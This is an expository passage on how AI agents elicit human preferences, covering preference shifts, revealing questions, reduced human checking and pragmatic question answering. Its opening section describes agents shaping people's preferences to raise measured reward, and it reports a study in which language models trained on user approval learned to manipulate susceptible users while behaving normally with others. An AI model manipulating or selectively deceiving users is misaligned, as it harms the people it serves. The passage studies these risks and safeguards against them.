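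The problem is more serious if θ itself can change. Suppose a traveller's favourite journey is worth 6 units to them and the coach is worth 5. If the agent shows them only coaches for a year, they come to love coaches and value them at 8. The agent has raised the reward from 6 to 8 as judged by their new preferences, but lowered it from 6 to 5 as judged by their old ones. An agent that maximises the person's reward as measured at the end of the year will show them only coaches.

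There is some evidence that training can produce manipulative behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to manipulate them and behaved normally with the rest.

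Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove guarantees for assistance games that hold even if the person's preferences change from round to round, as long as the sequence of preferences is fixed before the game begins. They also prove that if preferences respond to what has happened in the game, there are fundamental limits to how well the person and the assistant can learn.

### Safeguards and their difficulties

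*Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) proposes that an agent should treat answers only as evidence about something its actions can't affect, so that it has nothing to gain from steering them. This works for the commuter, since the agent can't change how often the train is crowded. But when a preference forms during the conversation, the method doesn't work, because the answer isn't evidence of any earlier fact.

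Another approach is to compare the person's preferences with what they would have been without the agent's influence. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) predicts how someone's preferences would develop if a system weren't trying to influence them, and penalises the system for large departures from that prediction. In the paper's simulations, this avoided manipulation while keeping people engaged. But someone has to choose what to compare against, and a change that happens without the agent isn't necessarily good, as with the commuter who gives up on trains after one bad morning.

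A designer could also make the agent short-sighted, so that it cares only about the present answer and has no reason to shape later ones. It would then have no reason to offer the second train journey either, because the trial loses 0.25 units now and the benefit comes later. Judging everything by the person's original preferences has a similar drawback, since it counts any new taste as a loss.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight definitions of what an agent should aim for when preferences can change. Each one either permits influence that people might not want or makes the agent too cautious to be useful. For ordinary bookings, the most practical safeguard is probably to let the agent choose what the person tries next, but have it avoid swaying their opinion afterwards. It can make the choice openly and with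 their consent, then ask what they thought in neutral wording, with the options in random order.

### Questions that suit a learner

| Query | Example | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Offer a trial | "Would you like to try the train once more before we settle on the coach?" | Proofs and simulations by Chan and colleagues |
| Ask about the experience | "How was the train today?" | The same simulations, where requests that revealed the last result made people easier to help |
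| Ask about the next-best option | "What would you take if the 9.15 were full?" | The proof by Abdel Sadek and colleagues that the favourite alone reveals little about the rest |
| Ask again later | "You turned down the early train in March. Is that still right?" | The method of Yao and colleagues (2021), which returns to early rejections |

The evidence for trials is mostly theoretical. In one of Chan and colleagues' variants, the agent could either act or let the person act. The trained agents first tried options on the person's behalf, then watched what the person chose and acted on that choice. They tried options first only when their model allowed for learning. Pandya and colleagues' experiment supports the idea that suggestions can help real people explore, but its participants were learning which machine paid most, which isn't quite the same as learning what they like.

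Asking again is useful only if the person has had relevant new experience since their last answer. A commuter who has taken only coaches since that first crowded train will give the same reply in June as in March, so the agent should wait until they have taken another train. It should also start with options close to what they already know. Yao and colleagues (2022) assume that people judge such options most accurately, which is plausible. Someone who has taken many regional trains can say something useful about a slightly faster one, but probably not about a sleeper train to Vienna.

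## What a question tells the person about the agent

Suppose the traveller in the train example can't tell whether the agent already knows which fare they want, so they give that a probability of 0.5. The agent asks, "Window or aisle?" The traveller assumes that an agent that knew the fare would ask about the seat with probability 0.9. They assume that an agent that didn't know would probably ask about the fare instead, and would ask about the seat with probability only 0.2. By Bayes' rule, their belief that the agent knows the fare rises to

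(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82.

If the agent had asked about the fare, that belief would have fallen to 0.11.

An agent that chose the seat question for its information gain has misled the traveller. It is only 80 per cent sure of the fare, but it asks about the seat because that answer would give it 1 bit of information, while the fare answer would give it 0.72. It would have asked about the seat even if it had known the fare, so the question doesn't show whether the agent knows the fare. The traveller's arithmetic is correct, but they wrongly assumed that the agent asks about the most important thing first. An agent that chose its first question by value of information would have asked about the fare, and the traveller would have interpreted that question correctly.

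The mistake can also change what the traveller does next. Suppose that mentioning the fare unprompted takes 1 unit of effort, the wrong fare is a loss of 10 units, and the traveller expects an agent that doesn't know which fare they want to guess wrong half the time. Before the question, they think there is a 0.5 chance that the agent doesn't know, so saying nothing has an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.5 units, and they would speak up. After the question, they put that chance at 0.18, so the expected loss is 0.18 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.9 units, and they keep quiet. If they are the one traveller in five who wants the fast train, the agent then books the cheap one.

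### How to choose a revealing question

A *revealing question* shows the person what the agent has and hasn't learned. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) gives a method for finding one. In its example, a robot arm that puts away dishes has learned that it should stack them, but not how high above the table to carry them. If it chooses its questions only to gain information, it may ask the person to choose between a low movement that stacks the dishes and a high one that doesn't. It learns a lot about height from the answer, but anyone watching will think it hasn't learned whether to stack them either.

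The method starts by summarising the agent's belief, which is too detailed for anyone to guess in full. For each possible θ, the agent works out which option it would choose and notes that option's features, such as its height. Averaging over the belief gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each feature, and together these form the summary

z* = (μ, σ).

In the dish example, the distance from the stack might have a mean and spread of 0, while height has a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.3. The summary describes what the agent would do, so it leaves out any uncertainty about θ that wouldn't affect its behaviour.

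Next comes a model of how the person reads a question Q. If μ_Q and σ_Q are the mean and standard deviation of the features across the options in the question, the person thinks that an agent with summary z would ask it with probability

P(Q | z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ_Q, σ_Q) − z‖²)

where ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared differences. In other words, the person expects the options to look like things the agent might do, and to differ only where the agent is unsure. The formula has no parameter for scale, so a designer has to put the features on comparable scales first. Measuring height in centimetres instead of metres would multiply its contribution by 10,000.

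The person also remembers only the last k questions, and assumes that the agent's knowledge stayed the same while it asked them. Their belief about the agent's belief is therefore

b_P(z) ∝ P(z) · Π P(Q_i | z)

where P(z) is what they thought beforehand and the product runs over those k questions. Their own answers don't appear, because someone who thinks the agent's knowledge hasn't changed must think that their answers taught it nothing. This is the least convincing part of the model. A traveller who has just said "cheap" will normally expect the agent to have taken it in.

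Finally, the agent scores each question by a weighted sum:

score(Q) = EIG(Q) + λ · b_P(z*)

The second term is how strongly the person would believe in the agent's true summary after seeing the question. The agent considers only information gain when λ = 0, and only what the question reveals when λ is very large.

### The trade-off in the train example

To apply the formula to trains, let the fare feature be 0 for cheap and 1 for fast, and the seat feature 0 for aisle and 1 for window. The agent is 80 per cent sure of "cheap" and has no idea about the seat, so the means are 0.2 and 0.5 and the spreads are 0.4 and 0.5. Suppose the traveller considers two summaries equally likely: this one, and one in which the agent already knows they want the cheap fare, so the fare's mean and spread are both 0. The agent has two possible questions, and the traveller always answers correctly.

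| Question | Information gain (bits) | Traveller's belief in the true summary | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap train with a window seat, or cheap train with an aisle seat? | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.43 | 2.30 |
| Cheap train with an aisle seat, or fast train with a window seat? | 0.72 | 0.58 | 1.30 | 2.47 |

Both options in the first question are cheap, which fits an agent that knows the fare perfectly. The squared difference is 0 for that agent and 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.2 for the real one, so the question lowers the traveller's belief in the truth from 0.5 to 0.43. The second question raises it to 0.58. (These figures scale the probabilities of the two questions to add up to one.)

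Habibian and colleagues recommend starting with λ = 1, but here the agent asks the misleading question unless λ exceeds about 1.9. Because λ converts a probability into bits, it has no natural value, and a designer has to try several. An agent with thousands of candidate questions may not face such a sharp choice, because it can often find one that does well on both measures.

The example also shows why the traveller's memory matters. One question moves the traveller only from 0.5 to 0.58. Three equally revealing questions would move them to 0.73 if they remembered all three, but only to 0.58 if they remembered just the last one.

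### Why the questions become more revealing

Habibian and colleagues offer a proof that an agent using the weighted sum asks increasingly revealing questions. They assume that the person has fixed preferences and always picks the option they value most. Each further question then adds less information, so the first term of the score shrinks to zero. That leaves only λ · b_P(z*), which is largest for the most revealing question.

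The middle step needs one more assumption. Suppose a traveller could value an hour at any amount between £0 and £40 and always answers correctly. The agent can ask whether they would pay £20 to save an hour, then ask about £10 or £30 depending on the answer, and so on. Each answer halves the range and gives exactly one bit of information, however many questions came before.

The conclusion does hold if there is a limit to what the agent can learn, for example because θ has finitely many possible values. The expected gains from all its questions then can't add up to more than its initial uncertainty, which is 1.72 bits in the train example, so they must eventually approach zero. This is true even if the person makes mistakes, provided the answer model allows for them. If the agent asks a question with information gain g, the person's resulting belief in z* can be at most g/λ lower than the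 most revealing question would have made it, because otherwise the agent would have asked that question instead. This maximum gap shrinks as g does.

The agent's questions may become revealing before it has learned what the person wants. With a large λ, they may be revealing from the start, and the agent may learn very little from them. The score has no penalty for asking, so the agent in the proof keeps asking after it has nothing left to learn. Each of those questions interrupts someone, so a designer would need to add a stopping rule. The proof also assumes that θ stays the same, so it doesn't cover people who are still discovering their preferences.

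### Tests of the method

The researchers first tested whether people can tell what an agent knows from its questions. They recruited 50 people online to watch videos of a robot arm moving across a table. A person might care about the arm's height, its distance from a ball and whether it finished above a bowl. Each participant saw six sets of three questions. In half the sets the agent was unsure only about height, and in the other half it was unsure about both height and distance from the ball. After each set, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well the agent understood each preference. In both conditions, they gave significantly lower ratings to the preferences the agent was unsure about.

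All the questions in that study were revealing, so it doesn't show how much worse other questions would have been. A second online study, also with 50 people, compared questions that varied both height and the ball with questions that varied only one of them. Participants interpreted both kinds about equally well. The researchers expect combining features to work less well when there are many more than three.

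They then simulated 100 people answering 20 questions each, with a robot arm and with a car:

| How the agent chose its questions | Person's idea of what it had learned | How fast it learned |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Poor | Slowly |
| For information gain | No better than with random questions | Fast |
| To be revealing | Accurate | About as slowly as with random questions |
| By the weighted sum, λ = 1 | Accurate | Fast |

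The middle column shows only that the optimisation worked, because the simulated people worked out what the agent knew using the same formula that the agent was optimising. The last column is more informative. It shows that the agent could make its questions much more revealing without learning noticeably more slowly. In the arm simulation, even λ = 0.5 gave more revealing questions than information gain alone. Simulated people who remembered only the latest question never improved their estimate of what the agent knew, but those who remembered three did.

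Two studies with a real robot arm partly address the worry about circularity. In the first, ten people taught the arm to stack dishes, mark a target and sort objects. For each task, they answered eight questions from an agent that considered only information gain and eight from one that used the weighted sum. They rated the second agent's questions as easier to answer, more revealing and more focused on particular parts of the task. These differences were statistically significant, while ratings of how well the two agents learned did not differ significantly. However, the tests seem to treat several ratings from the same person as independent, which would overstate the evidence from ten people.

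The second study, with ten other people, is more convincing because it tested whether they were right about what the agent had learned. In a sorting task, the researchers secretly prevented the agent from learning which cup to pick up, whatever people answered. After 12 questions with the information-gain agent, people weren't sure whether it had learned the cup, the shelf or the position on the shelf. With the other agent, they correctly said it had learned the shelf and the position but not the cup.

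In a stacking task, the same people could stop teaching whenever they thought the agent was ready, which it usually was after two to four questions. With the information-gain agent, people never chose to stop and answered all 12 questions. With the weighted-sum agent, which asked revealing questions, they stopped after about six. One participant kept changing their preferences, so it was unclear when the agent was ready for them.

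These studies support a looser claim than the formula. People seem to assume the agent is unsure about whatever differs between the options and sure about whatever stays the same. None of the studies compared the formula with this simple rule or measured how many questions people remember. A designer could probably get much of the benefit by keeping features the agent is already sure about the same in every option.

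The studies also didn't test an agent that is confident and wrong. Suppose the agent is certain that a traveller wants a cheap train when they want a fast one. A revealing question will offer two cheap trains, which shows the traveller the mistake, but choosing either train won't correct it. The agent needs to accept "neither" as a reply and treat it as evidence that the traveller may not want a cheap train.

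Another weakness is that the agent predicts what the person thinks of it but never checks. Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, call this an open-loop model and tested whether people's actions could correct it. Participants learned whether a second character would stand still, move at random, head for a fixed goal or chase them, then steered their own character past it across a grid. An algorithm used the routes of 92 people to infer which behaviour they expected, and was right 45.2 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Most of its errors were between the two characters that were safe to walk past, or between the two that weren't.

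That is too inaccurate to rely on, but a conversation offers clearer signs than a route across a grid. A traveller who says "the fast one, please" without being asked probably thinks the agent doesn't know their preference. The agent can also ask the traveller what they think it still needs to find out.

### Telling the person directly

The idea that questions can make an agent's learning visible predates the formula. In *Transparent Active Learning for Robots* (2010), Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz had people teach a humanoid robot to recognise arrangements of coloured paper shapes, such as a small circle above a large one. The robot couldn't speak, so to ask whether the small red circle could go at the bottom, it pointed to the bottom shape, looked towards the small circles and lit up its ears in red.

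Five of the seven people who saw these gestures didn't realise they were questions. Some thought the robot was pointing out a relevant shape, or that its red ears meant it was angry.

| | People | Average accuracy of what the robot learned | Average teaching time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the gestures | 2 | 94% | 20 minutes |
| Saw no such gestures | 2 | 80% | 25 minutes |
| Misread the gestures | 5 | 71% | 32 minutes |

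This was a pilot study with nine people and no statistically significant results, so it only suggests that an unclear signal can be worse than none. Chao and colleagues thought that people who saw no gestures worked through the possibilities systematically, while the gestures discouraged the others from doing so.

People also draw conclusions when an agent stops asking questions, though not always the ones its designer intends. One of the two people who understood the gestures followed all of the robot's suggestions, but became sceptical when it stopped asking. He tested it repeatedly and sometimes added examples it hadn't asked for. About 12 per cent of all the examples he gave taught it nothing new. An agent could avoid this by telling the person when it has finished asking.

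*A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between implicit communication, where people infer what an agent has learned from its behaviour, and explicit communication through signals such as text or a display. An agent can use both, but explicit communication is often simpler for one that already communicates in words. For example, it could say, "I know you want the cheap fare. Would you like a window or an aisle seat?"

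In Merker and colleagues' study, explanations named the feature the agent was unsure about. They made the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer, and they reduced the 12 participants' workload. But participants didn't significantly prefer having explanations when they ranked the different versions. Some liked knowing what to look at, while others wanted to balance all the features themselves or weren't sure how much priority to give the named feature.

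That last doubt was reasonable. In the paper's simulations, people who attended only to the named feature taught the agent about it quickly, but when the agent had only one such feature to learn, its performance peaked early and then declined. A traveller who considers only the seat can tell the agent that they prefer the window, but not how much extra they would pay for it. The agent in the user study was also always right about which feature it hadn't learned, but a real agent sometimes won't be.

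Telling people what the agent believes changes what they do, so the agent has to interpret their behaviour differently. In *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024) studied people who used a joystick to guide a robot arm towards an object. In some trials, a screen showed the agent's estimate, as a percentage, of how likely each object was to be the goal. Participants intervened less when they could see these estimates, both in an online study with 25 people and in a study with ten people and a real robot arm.

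The researchers therefore changed the agent's answer model. The original version assumes that people dislike effort equally whatever the agent believes. The new one multiplies this dislike by the probability the agent has displayed for the person's true goal. If the agent favours the right object, the person has little reason to touch the joystick, but if it favours the wrong one, correcting it seems worth the effort. This makes letting go of the joystick evidence that the agent is right. In a third study, with 12 people and three kitchen tasks, participants needed significantly fewer inputs with the new version than with the original.

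The same reasoning works for a booking. Instead of asking about the fare, the agent could say, "I'll book the cheap fare unless you object." Suppose that people object 90 per cent of the time when this is wrong and 5 per cent of the time when it is right. If the traveller says nothing, the agent's belief in the cheap fare rises from 0.8 to

(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.97.

The expected loss from a wrong fare is now 0.2 units. People object in 22 per cent of cases, which adds 0.22 if objecting takes 1 unit of effort. The total is 0.42, and asking about the fare takes 1 unit, so the statement is better as long as reading it takes less than 0.58. But this depends on people checking the statement. If they notice a mistake only half the time, the total rises to 1.14 and the agent should ask.

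### When questions make people check less

People may also check an agent's recommendation less because it asked them questions first. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip to New York, with help from an assistant built on a language model. Half answered two questions before seeing its recommendation, and the other half saw the recommendation straight away. Each person made three decisions, and two of the recommendations broke a requirement listed on the screen. The researchers had prepared all the recommendations in advance, so the questions didn't affect how many mistakes they contained.

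| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Agreement that the assistant understood what mattered (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |

All four differences were statistically significant. People who had answered questions also felt less need to double-check, but they didn't report significantly more trust in the assistant in general.

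If this result carries over to real bookings, an agent that asks questions has to make about 25 per cent fewer faulty recommendations just to keep the number that get past the person from rising (0.75 × 52 = 39). A good question could easily achieve that when the faults come from not knowing what the person wants, but it won't help with other faults, such as misreading a timetable.

The effect was strongest for the topics the assistant had asked about. In one scenario, a person needed a smart lock working within a week. The assistant might ask whether they wanted to fit it themselves, then recommend an otherwise suitable lock that would take two weeks to arrive. People accepted 60 per cent of recommendations with a mistake in a part the assistant had asked about, compared with 43 per cent when the mistake was elsewhere. They pointed out the mistake in 23 per cent of cases, compared with 37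 per cent when it was elsewhere.

This complicates the seat-question example, where the traveller assumes that the agent knows whatever it doesn't ask about. In the study, people who had answered the assistant's questions accepted mistakes in the parts it hadn't asked about only slightly more often than people who had answered no questions (43 per cent against 39). Most of the extra acceptance came from people treating a topic as settled once they had discussed it. But the study isn't a direct test of the seat example, because participants had already sent the assistant their requirements and didn't need to guess whether it knew them.

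Zheng and colleagues also can't separate the effect of the question from that of the personalised recommendation that followed. The parts the assistant asked about always matched the person's stated preference, while the other parts followed a preference picked at random. People may look less closely at something that suits them. Participants also didn't have to live with the results, and might check a real apartment more carefully.

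The researchers suggest that an agent should run extra checks on the parts of its recommendation it has asked about, since people are least likely to catch mistakes there. It could also show which requirements it has checked, rather than marking a whole topic as dealt with. For example, after asking "Cheap or fast?", the agent should check that the train it has chosen still arrives before the traveller's noon meeting, and show them the arrival time.

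## When people answer the purpose behind the question

People also infer the questioner's purpose from a question, and they often answer with that purpose in mind. In *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts*, the psychologist Herbert Clark (1979) studied this by having a caller telephone 950 local merchants with ordinary questions. In one experiment she asked 100 liquor merchants, "Does a fifth of Jim Beam cost more than $5?" (A fifth is about 750 millilitres.) She began half the calls by saying she wanted to buy some bourbon, and the other half by saying she had $5 to spend.

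| What the merchant gave | "I want to buy some bourbon" | "I've got $5 to spend" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no only | 28% | 32% |
| Yes or no, and the price | 20% | 34% |
| The price only | 48% | 32% |
| Something else | 4% | 4% |

(The last column adds up to 102 in the original.)

Merchants mentioned the price about equally often after the two openings, 68 per cent after the first and 66 per cent after the second. But more of them gave only the price when the caller said less about her purpose. The share who said yes or no rose from 48 per cent after the first opening to 66 per cent after the second. When the caller had only $5, more merchants thought she wanted an answer to her literal question. The difference is modest and significant only on a one-sided test.

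A second experiment gives clearer evidence. The caller asked 200 restaurateurs about credit cards, using one of four wordings. These are the replies of those who could truthfully say yes:

| Question | Said yes | Said which cards they took |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you accept Master Charge cards?" | 100% | 6% |
| "Do you accept American Express cards?" | 100% | 0% |
| "Do you accept credit cards?" | 82% | 54% |
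| "Do you accept any kinds of credit cards?" | 66% | 89% |

Clark's explanation is that each wording suggests how many cards the caller has. Someone with one card would name it, so a "yes" is all she needs. Someone who asks about "any kinds" probably has several cards but not all of them, so she needs to hear which ones the restaurant takes. The restaurateur can work this out through pragmatic reasoning, by considering the wordings she could have used but didn't.

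The restaurateurs also gave information that the caller hadn't asked for. Of those who took no cards and were asked one of the two general questions, 38 per cent mentioned that they accepted cheques. Several said they were closed that night, because they assumed the caller planned to come for dinner.

### Questions as help with a decision

In *Questioning to resolve decision problems* (2003), the philosopher Robert van Rooy argues that people ask questions to help them decide what to do. In effect, he applies the expected value of information to conversations between people.

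Clark's account explains why one question can have two good answers. He notes that almost every shop in the area sold Jim Beam for between $5.59 and $5.79. A caller with only $5 learns from "yes" that she can't afford it, and the exact price wouldn't change her decision. But a caller who has found the whiskey for $5.70 elsewhere needs an exact price, such as "$5.59", to decide where to buy it.

The account also covers questions that can be answered with a list. A traveller who asks "Where can I buy a ticket?" needs only one convenient place, but an engineer who services the ticket machines needs to know every place that has one. Linguists call these the "mention-some" and "mention-all" readings. Van Rooy's *Utility of Mention-Some Questions* argues that the decision the questioner faces determines which reading is right.

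### Three kinds of answerer

*Why do you ask?* (Hawkins, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2015) turned this idea into a *Rational Speech Act model*, a mathematical model in which speaker and listener each reason about the other to a stated depth. The answerer knows the facts, w, and the questioner has a private goal, g, to learn some part of them. When an agent asks about preferences, the person is the answerer and w is θ.

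The model starts with a listener who takes words literally. P(w | q, a) is the probability this listener gives to the true facts after hearing answer a to question q. P_q counts only the part of the facts that the question literally asks about, and P_g only the part that matters for goal g. P(a) is how likely an answer is before anyone considers its content, so it can favour short answers. The three answerers are:

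- Literal: P(a | q, w) ∝ P(a) · P(w | q, a)
- Explicit: P(a | q, w) ∝ P(a) · P_q(w | q, a)
- Pragmatic: P(a | q, w) ∝ P(a) · Σ P(g | q) · P_g(w | q, a)

The literal answerer gives a true answer without trying to address the question well. The explicit answerer tries to be informative about what the question literally asks. The pragmatic answerer first works out what the questioner probably wants to know, using Bayes' rule:

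P(g | q) ∝ P(q | g) · P(g)

It then averages over the possible goals, which is what the sum in its formula does.

P(q | g) is a model of the questioner, who chooses questions that should provide information about their goal:

P(q | g) ∝ exp( E[ D_KL( P_g(· | q, w) ‖ P_g ) ] − C(q) )

Here E is the average over the facts that might be true, and C(q) is the effort of asking. D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the answer changes the questioner's belief. So the questioner maximises expected information gain, but only about what they need to know.

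Each kind of answerer has a matching questioner, who expects that kind of answerer. The definitions aren't circular, because the pragmatic answerer assumes that an explicit questioner is asking. A parameter controls how consistently everyone picks the best option, much as β does in the noisy choice model.

To test the model against the whiskey calls, the researchers gave the simulated caller three possible goals: learning the price, learning whether it was above $5, or learning whether the shop took credit cards. The caller's opening remark changed how likely the first two were. The pragmatic answerer gave the exact price with probability 0.18 after "I'd like to buy some whiskey" and 0.11 after "I only have $5 to spend". The explicit answerer behaved the same way after both remarks because its formula doesn't include context. Real merchants also gave the price alone less often after the second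 remark, but their rates were much higher, at 48 and 32 per cent. The researchers themselves chose the probabilities of the goals, so the test only checks that the model can behave as people do.

### How "dog?" comes to mean the poodle

A guessing game from the same paper illustrates the difference between the explicit and pragmatic answerers. A dalmatian, a poodle, a cat and a whale are behind four gates. The questioner has to find one of them and can ask only one question, which must be "dalmatian?", "dog?", "pet?" or "animal?" The answerer knows where all the animals are and responds by opening one gate.

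Suppose the questioner asks "dog?" The explicit answerer is equally likely to show either dog, since both fit the question. The pragmatic answerer reasons that someone looking for the dalmatian could have asked "dalmatian?" and been certain of the result, whereas someone looking for the poodle had no better question. It is therefore more likely to show the poodle.

A simplified version of the model puts numbers on this. Suppose the questioner picks each question in proportion to the chance that an explicit answerer would then show the right animal. For someone who wants the dalmatian, those chances are 1 for "dalmatian?", 1/2 for "dog?", 1/3 for "pet?" and 1/4 for "animal?", so they ask "dog?" with probability

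(1/2) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) = 0.24.

For someone who wants the poodle, the first chance is 0, so they ask "dog?" with probability 0.46. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the questioner wants the poodle is 0.46 / (0.46 + 0.24) = 0.66. The same calculation for every question gives:

| Question | Wants the dalmatian | Wants the poodle | Wants the cat | Wants the whale |
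|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dalmatian?" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Dog?" | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0 | 0 |
| "Pet?" | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0 |
| "Animal?" | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.56 |

Each question points to the one animal that no narrower question covers. This works only if the answerer knows which questions are available. If the questioner could also ask "poodle?", the two dogs would be equally likely after "dog?"

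### Two experiments with the guessing game

For the first experiment, Hawkins and colleagues recruited 125 people online and excluded 11 who were confused by the instructions or weren't native English speakers. Each participant played both roles, choosing a question for each of the four animals as the questioner and a gate for each of the four questions as the answerer. They never saw how a round turned out, so they couldn't learn the code by trial and error.

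People mostly followed the pattern in the table. They asked "dog?" to find the poodle, "pet?" to find the cat and "animal?" to find the whale, and as answerers they opened the matching gates. The researchers compared these choices with the models' predictions:

| | Correlation for answerers | Correlation for questioners |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Pragmatic | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The literal models predicted no preference, so they have no correlation to report. The explicit answerer performs worse than its correlation suggests. It predicts that someone who hears "animal?" is equally likely to open any gate, but real participants strongly favoured the whale. This is good evidence that people answering a question think about why someone asked it.

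The questioner results don't distinguish between the two models, because both predict the same ranking of questions and differ only in how strong the preferences are. For example, an explicit questioner who wants the poodle prefers "dog?", because it gives a one-in-two chance, and a pragmatic questioner prefers it more strongly.

The second experiment tested the questioner directly. There were only three animals, the dalmatian, the poodle and the cat. The questioner wanted to find one of the two dogs and could ask either "dalmatian?" or "cat?" An explicit questioner looking for the poodle would have no preference between the questions, since neither mentions it. A pragmatic questioner would ask "cat?", expecting the answerer to reason that anyone looking for the dalmatian would have asked about it.

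The researchers recruited 50 people and excluded 10. When participants needed the poodle, they tended to ask about the cat, but the result just missed significance (p = 0.058). On first trials, they showed no preference (p = 0.79).

The reported statistics imply that 26 of the 40 participants asked about the cat. Only about 15 had the poodle as their first goal, and about half of them asked about the cat. With so few people, the test would usually have missed even a fairly strong preference, so the first-trial result isn't much evidence against the pragmatic questioner. Among those who had already searched for the dalmatian, about three quarters asked about the cat, which fits the researchers' suggestion that people considered the other goal only after they'd had it themselves.

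The evidence is therefore much stronger for pragmatic answerers than for pragmatic questioners, although the instructions did ask answerers to keep the questioner's constraints in mind. In an earlier version that emphasized such points less, the answers looked like a mixture of explicit and pragmatic ones, but that version also had other problems.

### Inferring the decision

The 2015 model measures how much questioners learn, but not how useful the information is to them. *Relevant answers to polar questions* (Hawkins, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2025) brings the model closer to van Rooy's account. A polar question, such as "Do you have iced tea?", calls for a yes or a no. Suppose a bar has run out of iced tea but has iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay. "No" is a complete answer, but most people would mention the iced coffee.

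In the new model, the answerer infers the questioner's *decision problem*. This consists of the possible situations, the actions open to the questioner, the value of each action in each situation, and what the questioner believes about the situation. The reasoning has three steps:

1. A basic answerer says only what is true and strictly answers the question.
2. The questioner expects this basic answerer, and tends to choose the question whose answer would most improve their decision.
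3. The pragmatic answerer uses Bayes' rule to infer the decision problem from the question, then chooses a reply that will help with it.

Linglib, an online library that sets out linguistic theories in code, gives the score for a reply r in the third step. With the symbols changed to avoid a clash with earlier ones, it is

U(r) = κ · Σ P(D | q) · V(D, r) + (1 − κ) · log P(w | r) − c · C(r)

The sum runs over the possible decision problems D, and V(D, r) is how well the questioner can do on D after hearing the reply r. The second term rewards replies that say more about the situation, whether or not the extra information is useful. C(r) is the length of the reply, and κ and c are weights.

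In the iced tea experiment, the best-fitting values of κ and c were both 0.96. Usefulness therefore counts for nearly everything, and each item the bartender mentions costs about as much as one point of value. On a ten-point scale, a customer who wants iced tea values iced coffee at 5.7, soda at 3.6 and Chardonnay at 2.4. The fitted value of getting nothing is 3.4. If the bartender is sure what the customer wants, and we ignore the small second term, the replies compare like this:

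| Reply after "No" | Best result for the customer | Items mentioned | Value minus length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 3.4 | 0 | 3.4 |
| Iced coffee | 5.7 | 1 | 4.7 |
| Soda | 3.6 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Chardonnay | 3.4 | 1 | 2.4 |
| All three | 5.7 | 3 | 2.7 |

The bartender should mention the iced coffee and stop. Listing everything doesn't help, because the customer would choose the iced coffee anyway.

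Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues (2023), in *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines*, had collected answers from real people. They recruited 162 participants and excluded four. Each participant read four of 30 short scenes like the one in the bar and typed a reply. The model's predictions, as Linglib gives them, are close to the shares of people's answers:

| What the reply offered | People | Model |
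|---|---|---|
| Only the best alternative | 52% | 62% |
| No alternative | 20% | 22% |
| A similar option | 18% | 14% |
| Everything available | 10% | Under 1% |
| An unrelated option | 0% | Under 1% |

The model's clearest mistake is that it almost never lists everything, while one in ten people did. The researchers also set its parameters to match these same answers, so some agreement was to be expected.

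People might mention iced coffee only because it is the drink most like iced tea. Another experiment, which recruited 130 people and excluded 11, separated similarity from usefulness. *Modeling Decision Problems for Relevant Answers to Polar Questions*, by Tsvilodub, Franke and Hawkins, gives an example in which someone asks, "Do you have a blanket?" You have no blanket, but you have a pillow, a sleeping bag, some bubble wrap and a carpet. In one version the questioner is having friends to stay for a sleepover, and in the other they have to pack a large mirror. The question and the list are the same in both versions, but the sleeping bag is the most useful alternative for the sleepover and the bubble wrap is the most useful for the mirror.

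People adjusted their answers to the questioner's purpose. Across 12 such pairs of situations, they were more likely to mention an item in the situation where it was useful. In a third of replies, people offered only the most useful item, while in 10 per cent they offered the one most similar to what the questioner had asked for. They listed everything in only 3 per cent.

The model also matched these answers well, but with κ = 0.29 instead of 0.96. Taken literally, these values mean that people cared mainly about usefulness in one experiment and mainly about being informative in the other, which is hard to believe when the tasks were so similar. The model seems to describe the pattern of answers better than it explains people's motives. A designer who used it would have to refit the weights for each new use.

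The model gave a full list of cards a probability of 0.12 after the narrowest question and 0.66 and 0.75 after the two broader ones. Twenty-five people who answered the same credit card questions also gave a full list more often after the broader ones.

People's explanations offer some further support. In *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering*, Tsvilodub, Hawkins and Franke (2025) replaced parts of the model with a language model and also asked 50 people why a reply like "No, but we have iced coffee" made sense. People referred to what the questioner wanted in 43 per cent of the explanations, and to features that would serve that goal in 20 per cent. In 21 per cent, they said only that the requested and offered items were similar.

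### When a misread purpose distorts the answer

None of these experiments involved an agent asking people about their preferences. But the same reasoning should apply, because a traveller who answers a booking agent also has to guess how the agent will use the answer. If the traveller guesses wrong, an honest answer can still mislead the agent.

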